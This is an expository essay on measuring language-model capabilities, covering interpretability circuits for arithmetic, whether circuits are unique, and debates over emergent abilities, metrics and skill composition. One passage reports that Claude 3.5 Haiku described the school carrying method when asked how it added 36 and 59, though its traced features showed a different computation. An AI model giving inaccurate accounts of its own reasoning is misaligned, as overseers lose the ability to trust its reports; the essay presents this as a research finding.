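The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of rule, but they had defined the types after looking at the neurons, which makes a good match easier to get. Switching off all the neurons of one type was a better test. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems where that type of rule should apply, and by less on problems where it shouldn't. So the labels partly predict what the neurons do.

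The rules also help to explain mistakes. Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had at least as many matching neurons as those it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. The developers of Pythia 6.9B published versions from throughout its training. The rules built up gradually during that training, and they already explained most of the arithmetic in the earliest version the team studied. The team found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

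### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, computes 36 + 59. Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a substitute network that approximates the neurons' computations using 30 million units, called features, that are easier to interpret. They traced which features influenced the answer, then tested some of these findings by intervening in the original model.

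They found two paths running in parallel. One estimates the answer as "near 92". The other uses only the last digits, and a feature that works like an entry in an addition table turns "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "ends in 5". Combining the two results gives 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the features they traced in that conversation were the same as before and did not carry a digit. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it computes an answer.

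### Whether these models have addition

If having addition means giving the right results, whether a network has it depends on the range of numbers. The small network has addition with remainders for all its inputs but not ordinary addition, since it outputs 37 for 100 + 50. The models in the 2024 study usually add correctly when the sum is at most about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Haiku can at least add two-digit numbers like 36 and 59.

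Requiring the written method, with columns and carrying, is too strict a test of whether a model has the skill of addition. None of these models would pass, but neither would a person who works out 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1. A looser test might require one general procedure. The small network's rotations would probably pass that test, but the bag of heuristics probably wouldn't. Claude 3.5 Haiku is borderline, because its two paths form an orderly procedure but Lindsey and colleagues also describe them as heuristics.

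The claim that part of the model "computes addition" doesn't make clear which standard applies. Taken literally, the claim is only about results, so a circuit that stored memorised sums would qualify. This ambiguity also helps explain why Yan and colleagues and Bie and colleagues could disagree about whether models match patterns or follow a procedure. A network can do some of both, and neither description is enough to predict which sums it will get right.

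The method is still worth knowing because it helps predict results on untested inputs. Column addition extends to numbers of any length. A rough estimate plus the last digit is enough for two-digit numbers, but the estimate would have to be far more precise for much longer ones.

Networks trained on the same task may not use the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that small networks learn different circuits for modular addition when researchers change the training settings, but argues that these circuits all implement one abstract algorithm. Whether two such networks share a skill then depends on how abstractly we describe the method.

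### Unused capabilities and shared skills

Finding a circuit could support the claim that a model has a capability it never shows in behavioural tests. Anwar and colleagues suggest that this might give stronger assurance about what a model could do after fine-tuning. It might also distinguish a capability that works well but is rarely used from one that is unreliable, which is hard to do with Harding and Sharadin's test for whether a model is trying.

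Circuits can also show that two tasks use the same skill. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute an observation ended. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model seems to have added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, to predict that the volume appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

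This is better evidence of a shared skill than a correlation between test scores, because changing the part used for plain sums also changed the result on a different task. Without this evidence, a tester who gave the model an arithmetic test and a citation test might count two separate capabilities. But to complete the citation, the model also has to work out which numbers to add.

A similar experiment worked across languages. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. This was a forceful intervention, because the new features had to be six times as active as in their original prompt. Still, the result is hard to explain if the model uses separate mechanisms for each language.

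### Several circuits for one behaviour

Several circuits in a network may reproduce the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average. In further experiments, larger networks had many more explanations, while networks that had to learn several tasks had fewer.

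The problem also occurs in pretrained language models, not just toy networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative groups were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Setting neurons to zero also led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

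Results from Makou and colleagues suggest that many apparently rival circuits are different samples of one mechanism, and that researchers can find its stable part by repeating the search. The team extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, varying how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits contained different connections but did the same thing. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The team also trained small networks that used two different methods, and its tests detected the difference.

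In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found much deeper disagreement. He searched GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, for circuits that complete sentences like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". He used thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published software. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and the circuits' behaviour agreed hardly more than chance would predict. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones.

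These two results are compatible because Makou and colleagues used one search method and changed the inputs, whereas Mahale changed the method. He studied only one model and one task, and more than half of his combinations produced no usable circuit. Even so, the circuits were not arbitrary, since pairs of the same size disagreed about the layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits.

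Interpretability researchers can also reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues, who in 2024 defended their method partly by arguing that its explanations let researchers predict and control what a model does. For researchers who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving out each component.

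The practical reply works better for some claims than for others. If 85 circuits all compute XOR, the network can compute XOR whichever one we choose. But a claim that the network uses a particular method needs evidence against the alternatives. A claim that a developer has removed a dangerous capability needs the same kind of evidence, because deleting one circuit may leave another that does the same thing.

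### Searching a whole model

To show that a model lacks a capability under this definition, researchers would have to rule out every circuit that could provide it. Mahale counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, so the number of possible sets of connections has 9,781 digits, and frontier models are far larger. A search for circuits might also miss a mechanism that is better described another way. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites early work that described a network as a machine moving between a limited set of states.

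The words "any part" in the definition also cause a problem. A network has so many possible circuits that some may compute a function the model has no way to use. Counting these as skills would be as unhelpful as saying that a model can do anything it might output by luck. A more sensible definition would require that a prompt or a little fine-tuning could connect the circuit to the model's output. This brings back some of the difficulties of elicitation, but the tester would know which circuit to try to connect.

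Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method is far from a complete search. It gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. It also did not explain the attention patterns, which determine where information moves. They present their examples as existence proofs that particular mechanisms operate in particular cases, and compare their tools to an early microscope. That is a fair defence of their claims about addition, but a developer who wants to say that a frontier model cannot write exploits needs evidence about the parts of the model that nobody has examined.

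## How the choice of metric can create or remove a sudden jump

A developer who cannot search a model for every dangerous capability might still hope to predict one by testing smaller models and extending the trend. This works only if scores improve steadily with scale. Scores for emergent abilities seem to jump instead, and researchers disagree about whether the jump comes from the models or from the metric.

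### The 2022 definition and its evidence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a scaling curve, the score stays close to chance up to some critical scale and then climbs well above chance. But an ability that is absent in small models might still be predictable, because a small model could fail every question and still give some other sign that a larger one will succeed.

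One of their examples is arithmetic in GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2020. The test mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's score stayed near zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion parameters). LaMDA, a Google family, showed the same pattern, but its score rose at about 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters). The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes earlier figures for three-digit addition alone. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

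Wei and colleagues recognized that the critical scale for a task can differ between models. PaLM, a later Google family, beat chance with 62 billion parameters on 14 tasks where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had not, perhaps because it had better training data or because its tokenizer split numbers into single digits. They also described how GPT-3 failed, at every size, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without the design change they had proposed, so their explanation for GPT-3's failure turned out to be unnecessary.

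Wei and colleagues also warn in their 2022 paper that requiring an exact match on a long answer "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They checked six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many researchers. Among LaMDA models too small to beat chance, the loss on the correct answer still fell as the models got larger, so the small models were improving in a way that the scores did not reflect.

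However, Wei and colleagues considered the metric at best an incomplete explanation. Some of the jumps occurred on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a model to get a long answer exactly right. They also could not use the loss to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

### How steady improvement can look like a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the worry about metrics into a mathematical model. They start from the observation that loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, and assume for illustration that it follows a power law:

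loss = (N/c)^α

N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative number, so every tenfold increase in N divides the loss by the same amount. Since loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, that probability is

p = e^(−loss)

and it rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens, and that the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Under an exact-match rule, the model succeeds only if all L tokens are right:

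accuracy ≈ pᴸ

If the tester counts wrong tokens instead, the expected number is

errors ≈ L(1 − p)

With an answer of five tokens, the two metrics behave very differently.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Accuracy (all five right) | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

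When p goes from 0.3 to 0.6, the expected number of errors falls by 1.5 and accuracy rises by less than 8 percentage points. When p goes from 0.6 to 0.9, the expected number of errors falls by 1.5 again, but accuracy rises by 51 points. Someone who looks only at accuracy therefore sees little change and then a sudden jump.

The same arithmetic explains much of the pattern in the figures for three-digit addition. Suppose every answer has three digits, each digit is one token, and mistakes are independent. Accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% on whole answers then imply that the models got 22%, 43% and 93% of individual digits right. Whole-answer accuracy rose by about 6 points per doubling in model size between the first two models, and by about 19 points per doubling between the last two. The implied digit accuracy rose by about 19 points per doubling and then by about 13. Scoring digits instead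 of whole answers therefore turns an accelerating improvement into a slowing one. These digit accuracies are calculated from the formula, not measured, but they show that a leap from 8% to 80% on whole answers need not reflect a similar leap on individual digits.

In this mathematical model, longer answers shift the curve towards larger models without making it steeper, when we plot size on the usual logarithmic scale. For example, if every tenfold increase in size halves the loss, a model has to be about 210 times as large to get five-token answers right as often as the smaller model gets single tokens right. A researcher who tests a fixed range of sizes may therefore see only the later part of the curve for short answers, but also see the flat early part for long answers.

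Mistakes are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A missed carry can spoil several digits at once, and if mistakes always came together, a model with p = 0.9 would get 90% of its answers right instead of 59%. So pᴸ is only a rough guide and needs to be checked against real models.

### Tests too small to detect success

A small test can make low accuracy look like zero accuracy. The model with p = 0.3 gets about one answer in 411 completely right. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 78% chance of scoring zero. A researcher would need about 1,230 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one right answer.

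Schaeffer and colleagues call this a problem of resolution. On a test with 100 questions, the score can change only in steps of one percentage point, so the test cannot distinguish an accuracy of 0.2% from zero. Guessing causes a related problem on multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses on 100 questions with four options each will score 25% on average, but its score typically varies by about four points, so a model whose true accuracy is 28% would be hard to tell from one that guesses.

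Having too few model sizes can also make a change look abrupt. If one model in a family almost always fails and the next one up, 20 times as large, usually succeeds, nobody can tell from those two scores whether accuracy would have risen gradually in between.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 by scoring the same outputs in different ways. They asked four versions, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and to add four-digit numbers. When only exact matches counted as correct, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers stayed low and then jumped as the models got larger. They then used token edit distance, the number of tokens you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. By this metric, performance improved steadily with size.

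"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance. As answers got longer, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas predict.

Rescoring the same outputs is a good test because any difference between the two curves must come from the metric. But four model sizes are too few to show that a curve is smooth. The team had no access to versions between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so they could not test the 13-billion-parameter model at which Wei and colleagues had placed the rise.

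For a second test, the team surveyed published results from BIG-Bench. If sudden jumps come from the models, they should appear under every reasonable metric, but if they come from the scoring, they should be concentrated in a few metrics. To look for jumps automatically, the team used an existing formula called the emergence score:

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps)

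The score is large when the total change in results is much bigger than the typical change from one model size to the next. It is positive if the highest result comes from a larger model than the lowest result. By this measure, possible jumps appeared under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. The emergent abilities in a list that Wei annotated by hand appeared under only four metrics, and exact string match and multiple choice grade accounted for more than 92% of them. Multiple choice grade gives a model 1 if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

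The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. If most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics, most jumps would appear under them even if the metrics didn't cause the jumps. A better test compares different metrics on the same task. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, which makes the absence of jumps under the other metrics more informative.

The automatic search also depends on the cut-off. Berti and colleagues say the team was too strict in counting a result as emergent only if its emergence score was above 100. In their example, four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Dividing the total change of 85 points by the median step of 10 gives an emergence score of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. The hand-annotated list avoids this problem, but it depends on Wei's judgement.

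Schaeffer and colleagues also worry that a large enough search will find some jumps by chance. They put the number of combinations of task, metric and model family in BIG-Bench at about a million, but the figures they give (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000. The concern still applies with 88,000 combinations, since one chance jump per thousand would produce 88 of them.

The third test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" was to create jumps on purpose. The researchers trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as network size increased. They then defined a new metric, the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off, and on that metric the networks seemed to gain the capability suddenly. They produced a similar effect with networks that classify handwritten characters, by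 giving credit only when a network classified every character in a group correctly. Nobody had reported sudden jumps on such tasks before, so these experiments are convincing evidence that the choice of metric can produce a jump.

The vision experiments show that a score can jump without a sudden change in the model. The GPT-3 experiment is good evidence that the metric caused at least part of the best-known jump in arithmetic. Neither result shows that every capability arrives gradually. In a preprint from May 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The evidence much better supports their final version, in which they say only that the choice of metric is possibly responsible for some of these abilities and that others might genuinely appear abruptly.

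### Whether a nearly right sum counts

Wei replied, according to Quanta Magazine, that only the right answer matters for abilities such as arithmetic. A shop can't use a till that gets four digits out of five right. Wei also argues in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that emergent abilities are notable because they are hard to predict by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models, and because nobody specifies them in training, which only teaches a model to predict the next word.

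Edit distance is also a strange way to measure addition, because the number of wrong digits doesn't show how close an answer is to the correct number. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, but it is off by 7,000. If the sum is 2000 and the model answers 1999, all four digits are wrong even though the answer is off by one. Edit distance may not measure how close the model is to having a working method either.

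But a metric can be useful for prediction without measuring what a buyer wants. If a researcher can use small models' accuracy on single digits to predict when larger models will get whole sums right, the rise need not be a surprise. However, small errors in estimating p, the chance of getting each token right, matter more as answers get longer. If mistakes are independent, a 50-token answer is right about 8% of the time when p is 0.95, 36% when p is 0.98, and 61% when p is 0.99. A forecaster would therefore need a very precise estimate of p and some idea of how independent the mistakes are.

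So Wei's objection and the argument about metrics are partly about different things. Exact match is the right success condition for someone who needs correct sums, so a steep rise in exact-match accuracy is a real change for that person. It doesn't follow that the computations inside the model changed suddenly, or that smaller models showed no sign of the improvement.

### Whether the jumps really disappear

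Berti and colleagues also re-examined the plots that Schaeffer and colleagues had presented as smooth. They found irregular trends in edit distance for several answer lengths. They also criticised the logarithmic accuracy axis in the plots with additional test data, because it gives a rise from 1% to 10% as much space as a rise from 10% to 100%. For answers of three to five digits, accuracy goes from below 10% in the smaller models to about 100% in the largest, which Berti and colleagues argue is still a significant jump.

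Critics are right that the jump remains on an ordinary axis, although the original captions say it "evaporated". However, the mathematical model predicts a steep rise on that axis, and the logarithmic plot is meant to show that small models succeed occasionally. The more serious complaint is that Schaeffer and colleagues say the results match their formulas "qualitatively" but give no statistical test of the fit. With only four model sizes, a rough resemblance to pᴸ is weak evidence against a sudden change in p itself.

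Another objection is that some jumps remain when testers give partial credit. Wei and colleagues rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which compare a model's text with a reference answer and can give credit for a partial match. The jumps remained under all three metrics. Berti and colleagues take results like these as evidence that some abilities are emergent regardless of the metric.

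A metric that gives partial credit can still change abruptly. BLEU compares runs of one, two, three and four words and multiplies the match rates, so a translation that shares no run of four words with the reference can score zero even if most of its individual words are right. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both BLEU and ROUGE dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly, for example from 0.05 to 0.1. A jump in either score is poor evidence of a jump in the model's ability. Their reply does not cover BLEURT, which uses a trained network to judge how similar two texts are.

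Multiple-choice questions are a harder case for the metric explanation. The answer is often a single token, so pᴸ is just p and the length of the answer can't explain a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the jump to the cut-off in the multiple choice grade metric. With four options, a model that raises the probability of the correct option from 24% to 26% may go from wrong to right on that question. But a benchmark averages over many questions, and the average rises suddenly only if many of them cross the cut-off at about the same model size, which the cut-off itself doesn't explain. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, made a similar point to Quanta Magazine, saying that "we can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage" and that discontinuities remain even with one-step predictions or continuous metrics.

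### The Brier score and the level of guessing

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA with the Brier score to remove the cut-off from multiple choice. For each question, this score takes the probability the model gives to each option, subtracts 1 for the correct option or 0 for a wrong one, squares the differences and adds them up. Lower is better, and a perfect answer scores 0. LaMDA's sudden jumps in multiple choice grade disappeared under the Brier score.

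Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) object in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. They consider two models that each give the same probabilities for every question, on a test where each question has four options and each option is correct equally often.

| Probabilities given to A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Average Brier score |
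|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 25% | 1.5 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 25% (guessing) | 0.75 |

The first model always chooses A with complete confidence. Its Brier score is 0 when A is correct and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. The second gives every option the same probability and scores (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on every question. Its average score is half the first model's (lower is better), although neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the score for guessing, and count only scores below it as progress on the task.

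Du and colleagues applied this standard to the four LaMDA tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues had plotted. They had to assume that the plotted scores were divided by the number of options, because one score would otherwise be implausibly low. On that assumption, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing, and the smooth improvement among the smaller models could be a decline in misplaced confidence. Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper offers some support for this reading, because it reports that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities on three multiple-choice tasks. For the four plotted tasks, the disappearance of the jump is therefore much weaker evidence than it first seemed.

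The objection also applies to the loss curves for multiple-choice tasks in the 2022 paper. A model can reduce its loss by giving more probability to the correct option while also giving more to the wrong ones, but its choice of answer depends on the difference between them. Wei and colleagues found that in LaMDA, the probabilities of correct and incorrect options rose together on average and separated only at the scale where accuracy began to improve.

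### Scores that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

Du and colleagues also ran their own experiments, measuring progress by training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved copies about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted scores against loss, the scores from all three models fell on nearly the same curve. A small model trained for longer did about as well as a larger one trained for less time if their losses were equal. They found a similar pattern in 28 smaller models trained on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens.

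On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, the models scored no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are sets of exam questions in English and Chinese respectively, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The team therefore proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

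The metric can't easily explain the flat stretch on the exam questions. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two metrics that have no cut-off, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and both showed progress beyond guessing only after the loss fell below the threshold. Small samples are not a plausible explanation for MMLU either. Its test set has 14,042 questions, so chance variation is typically less than half a percentage point, and an accuracy of 27% would be easy to distinguish from 25%.

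RACE, a reading test, uses multiple-choice questions with solved examples in the prompt, as MMLU does, but its scores rose from the beginning, so the question format doesn't seem to explain why MMLU scores didn't. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains the difference, since RACE gives the model a passage that contains the relevant information, while MMLU requires broad knowledge. Another possibility is that some tasks require several skills, and the score can't improve until the model has all of them.

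The evidence for the two sets of word problems is weaker because the team scored them only by exact match. A model has to write out several correct steps to reach the answer, so the score might stay near zero even as each step became more reliable.

A threshold of this kind is also different from a sudden jump, because scores on the four benchmarks climbed gradually once loss fell below 2.2. The results fit the 2022 definition, since models with higher loss showed no sign of the capability on these tests and models with lower loss did. But they don't show that a little extra training took a model from guessing to mastery. A forecaster would be surprised that scores began to improve at all, after a long period in which even continuous metrics had shown no improvement.

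The value of 2.2 is specific to these models, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. Du and colleagues found the same close link between loss and scores in the LLaMA and Pythia families, but could not check the threshold in either. The largest Pythia model doesn't beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers did not release copies saved during training. Loss is also an incomplete guide to capabilities. Berti and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically on other tasks, after a change in the kind of text they were trained on.

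### Gradual change across many training runs

Later studies suggest that a jump can be real in each model while the model family changes gradually. Berti and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues, who trained small transformers on counting and on addition with the digits in reverse order. At each model size, they trained 200 to 250 copies that differed only in their random starting values. In a second experiment, they reset the final parts of two Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) to random values and continued training, repeating this 80 times with different random values.

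Near the model size where performance seemed to jump, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, with few in between. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose smoothly. The split between the two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous score based on loss, so an all-or-nothing metric can't have created it.

To see how this produces a sudden jump in a published curve, suppose that a failed run scores 5% and a successful one scores 95%.

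| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score over many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 14% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% |
| Large | 90% | 86% |

A team that trains one model of each size has an 81% chance of seeing scores jump from 5% to 95% and stay there. The jump is equally likely to come at the medium or the large size. A team that trained a hundred models of each size would see the average score rise steadily. Developers rarely train a very large model more than once, so nobody knows whether a published curve for those models reflects a sudden jump or a steady rise.

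According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) used Open LLM Leaderboard results to analyse 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with model size, although some curves went down as well as up. This is evidence that sudden jumps are not typical of open models as a group. But the models came from many developers who used different data and training methods. If one family jumps at 3 billion parameters, another at 7 billion and a third at 30 billion, the average over all of them will rise gradually.

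Gu and colleagues found sharper changes in a controlled experiment, which Berti and colleagues also describe. They mixed invented biographies into a large amount of web text and measured how well models learned the biographical facts. Learning changed abruptly at a certain model size and at a certain proportion of biographies in the mixture. Both changes appeared in the loss on held-out text, which has no exact-match rule or cut-off. Nanda and colleagues found a similar change in a small network trained on addition with remainders, but it came during training rather than with an increase in size. A smoother metric does not remove the jump in cases like these, but they come from small or artificial settings, and none of the studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether the largest commercial models acquire capabilities in the same way.

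## How combining skills can produce a sudden rise

Some jumps in performance remain when researchers replace an all-or-nothing metric with a continuous one. Several theories attribute them to the structure of the task. If a task requires many skills at once, a model will keep failing until it has nearly all of them.

### The product rule

When a task requires five independent skills, the chance of success is the product of the chances of getting each skill right. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, show how this could produce a steep rise during training. In their simple model, a network has a fixed probability p of learning each skill at every training step, and it never forgets one. The probability that it has learned all n skills after t steps is

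P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, the probabilities are as follows.

| Training steps | A given skill learned | All five skills learned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 12% |
| 20 | 88% | 52% |
| 40 | 99% | 93% |

From step 5 to step 10, the probability that the network has a given skill rises by 24 points, while the probability that it has all five rises by only 11. From step 10 to step 20, these probabilities rise by 23 and about 40 points. Adding skills causes surprisingly little delay. The network is more likely than not to have every skill in a set of five after 20 steps, in a set of ten after 26, and in a set of a hundred after 48. Okawa and colleagues therefore expect an "explosion of capabilities" in a model that keeps learning basic skills.

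The table gives averages over many imagined training runs. In any single run, the network switches from failure to success when it learns the last missing skill. The steep rise also depends on the network learning each skill independently. If a network always learned all five skills together, the two columns would be identical.

Okawa and colleagues tested the idea on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They trained the models on four of the eight combinations of two shapes, two colours and two sizes, then asked them to draw the missing combinations. The models learned to draw combinations one change away from the training images around the 20th pass through the data. They suddenly began to draw the small blue triangle, which was two changes away, around the 40th pass.

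This experiment supports the product rule less than the paper's title suggests. The team defined accuracy as the product of three classifiers' probabilities, one each for shape, colour and size, so multiplication was built into the metric. When they added the three contributions instead, progress looked smooth. Much of the sudden rise also came from the models learning colour much later than shape and size, rather than from three gradual improvements multiplying together.

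### All-or-nothing scorers and all-or-nothing tasks

The algebra is the same as in Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about multi-token answers, with skills in place of tokens. We therefore can't tell from a steep curve whether the scorer imposed the all-or-nothing rule or the task required it.

When a teacher sets five unrelated sums and gives a mark only for a perfect page, the all-or-nothing rule is the teacher's choice. A pupil with four right answers has still done four sums, and another teacher could give four marks. In an attack on a computer, the task itself requires every step to succeed. The attacker may have to find a flaw, trigger it, get past a defence and take control of the machine, and won't get in if any of these steps fails. Testers should still give marks for each step to show how close a model is to a complete attack, even though a partial attack is no use to the attacker.

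The small blue triangle falls between these two cases, because a small red triangle may be good enough for one customer and useless to another.

### From falling loss to combined skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, try to derive the growth of combined skills from the smooth fall in loss. They imagine a long list of skills and a much longer list of short texts, with lines joining each text to the skills needed to understand it. This graph is bipartite, meaning every line runs between the two lists. One example is Terry Winograd's classic sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To understand it, a reader has to work out who "they" are, understand "because", and know something about permits and demonstrations.

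In the theory, every text requires k skills drawn at random, and multiple-choice questions such as "Who feared violence?" test whether the model has understood the text. Competence on a skill is the model's success rate on questions about randomly chosen texts that require that skill. Competence on a pair or larger combination of skills is its success rate on questions about texts that require all of them.

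Competence on a skill differs from the chance of getting one skill right in the product rule, because each text also requires k − 1 other skills. If a model misreads Winograd's sentence because it doesn't know what a permit is, the mistake also counts against its competence with pronouns. Arora and Goyal chose this conservative way of counting mistakes so that they wouldn't have to define what combining skills involves. Average competence is therefore the same for pairs of skills as for single skills, since both averages equal the model's overall success rate. Arora and Goyal must also show that the mistakes aren't concentrated on particular skills or pairs.

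Arora and Goyal prove that choosing each text's skills at random limits this piling up. If each text requires eight skills and the model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, their formula guarantees about 69% competence or better on four-fifths of the skills. If the error rate is 5%, the guarantee rises to about 83%.

The result can be extended to pairs of skills by joining the texts two at a time. A model that makes mistakes on 5% of single texts will make them on at most 10% of joined texts. Each joined text requires 16 skills, or eight random pairs. The calculation is then the same as for single skills at a 10% error rate, so the model has a competence of at least 69% on four-fifths of the pairs. Halving the error rate therefore extends the guarantee from single skills to pairs.

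The last step is to ask how much scale it takes to halve the mistakes. Arora and Goyal use a formula that researchers fitted to Chinchilla, a family of language models from DeepMind:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is an estimate of how unpredictable text is even for a perfect model. Multiplying both N and D by ten divides the second term by about 2.2 and the third by about 1.9, so the loss above 1.61 roughly halves. If a model is competent on combinations of k skills, a model with ten times the parameters and training data should therefore be about as competent on combinations of 2k skills. Training the larger model takes about a hundred times the computation.

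Most of these combinations can't have appeared in training. In an example from the paper, there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on 10¹⁰ tokens is good at using them singly. After three tenfold increases in data, to 10¹³ tokens, the model is good at combinations of eight. But 10,000 skills form more than 10²⁷ sets of eight, which is far more than the number of tokens in the training text.

Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because most tasks improve gradually with scale. Their theory does not predict a sudden jump, but it explains why a model may acquire combinations of skills soon after the single skills, without separate training on each combination.

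The result depends on four assumptions, which vary a lot in how easily anyone can check them.

| Assumption | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The loss above the minimum halves with ten times the parameters and data | Train models of different sizes; the minimum itself remains an estimate |
| Mistakes on the questions closely track the loss above the minimum | Ask people, since the corpus alone doesn't reveal the minimum |
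| Each text requires a random set of skills | List the skills and label many texts |
| Loss also falls on the kind of text that matters, such as mathematics | Measure loss separately for that kind of text |

The proof relies on its most doubtful assumption, that the skills each text requires are chosen at random. In real text, skills come in groups, so a passage that requires algebra often requires geometry too. If every mathematical text required the same eight skills, a model could fail at all eight while doing well overall. Arora and Goyal allow for separate categories of text, such as news and science, but still assume random combinations within each category.

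The link between questions and loss is also weaker than it looks. Arora and Goyal prove that suitable questions exist, but the questions in their proof are only about whether the next word is on one list or another. A model could do well on them without the understanding of the text that "Who feared violence?" is meant to test.

### Skill-Mix

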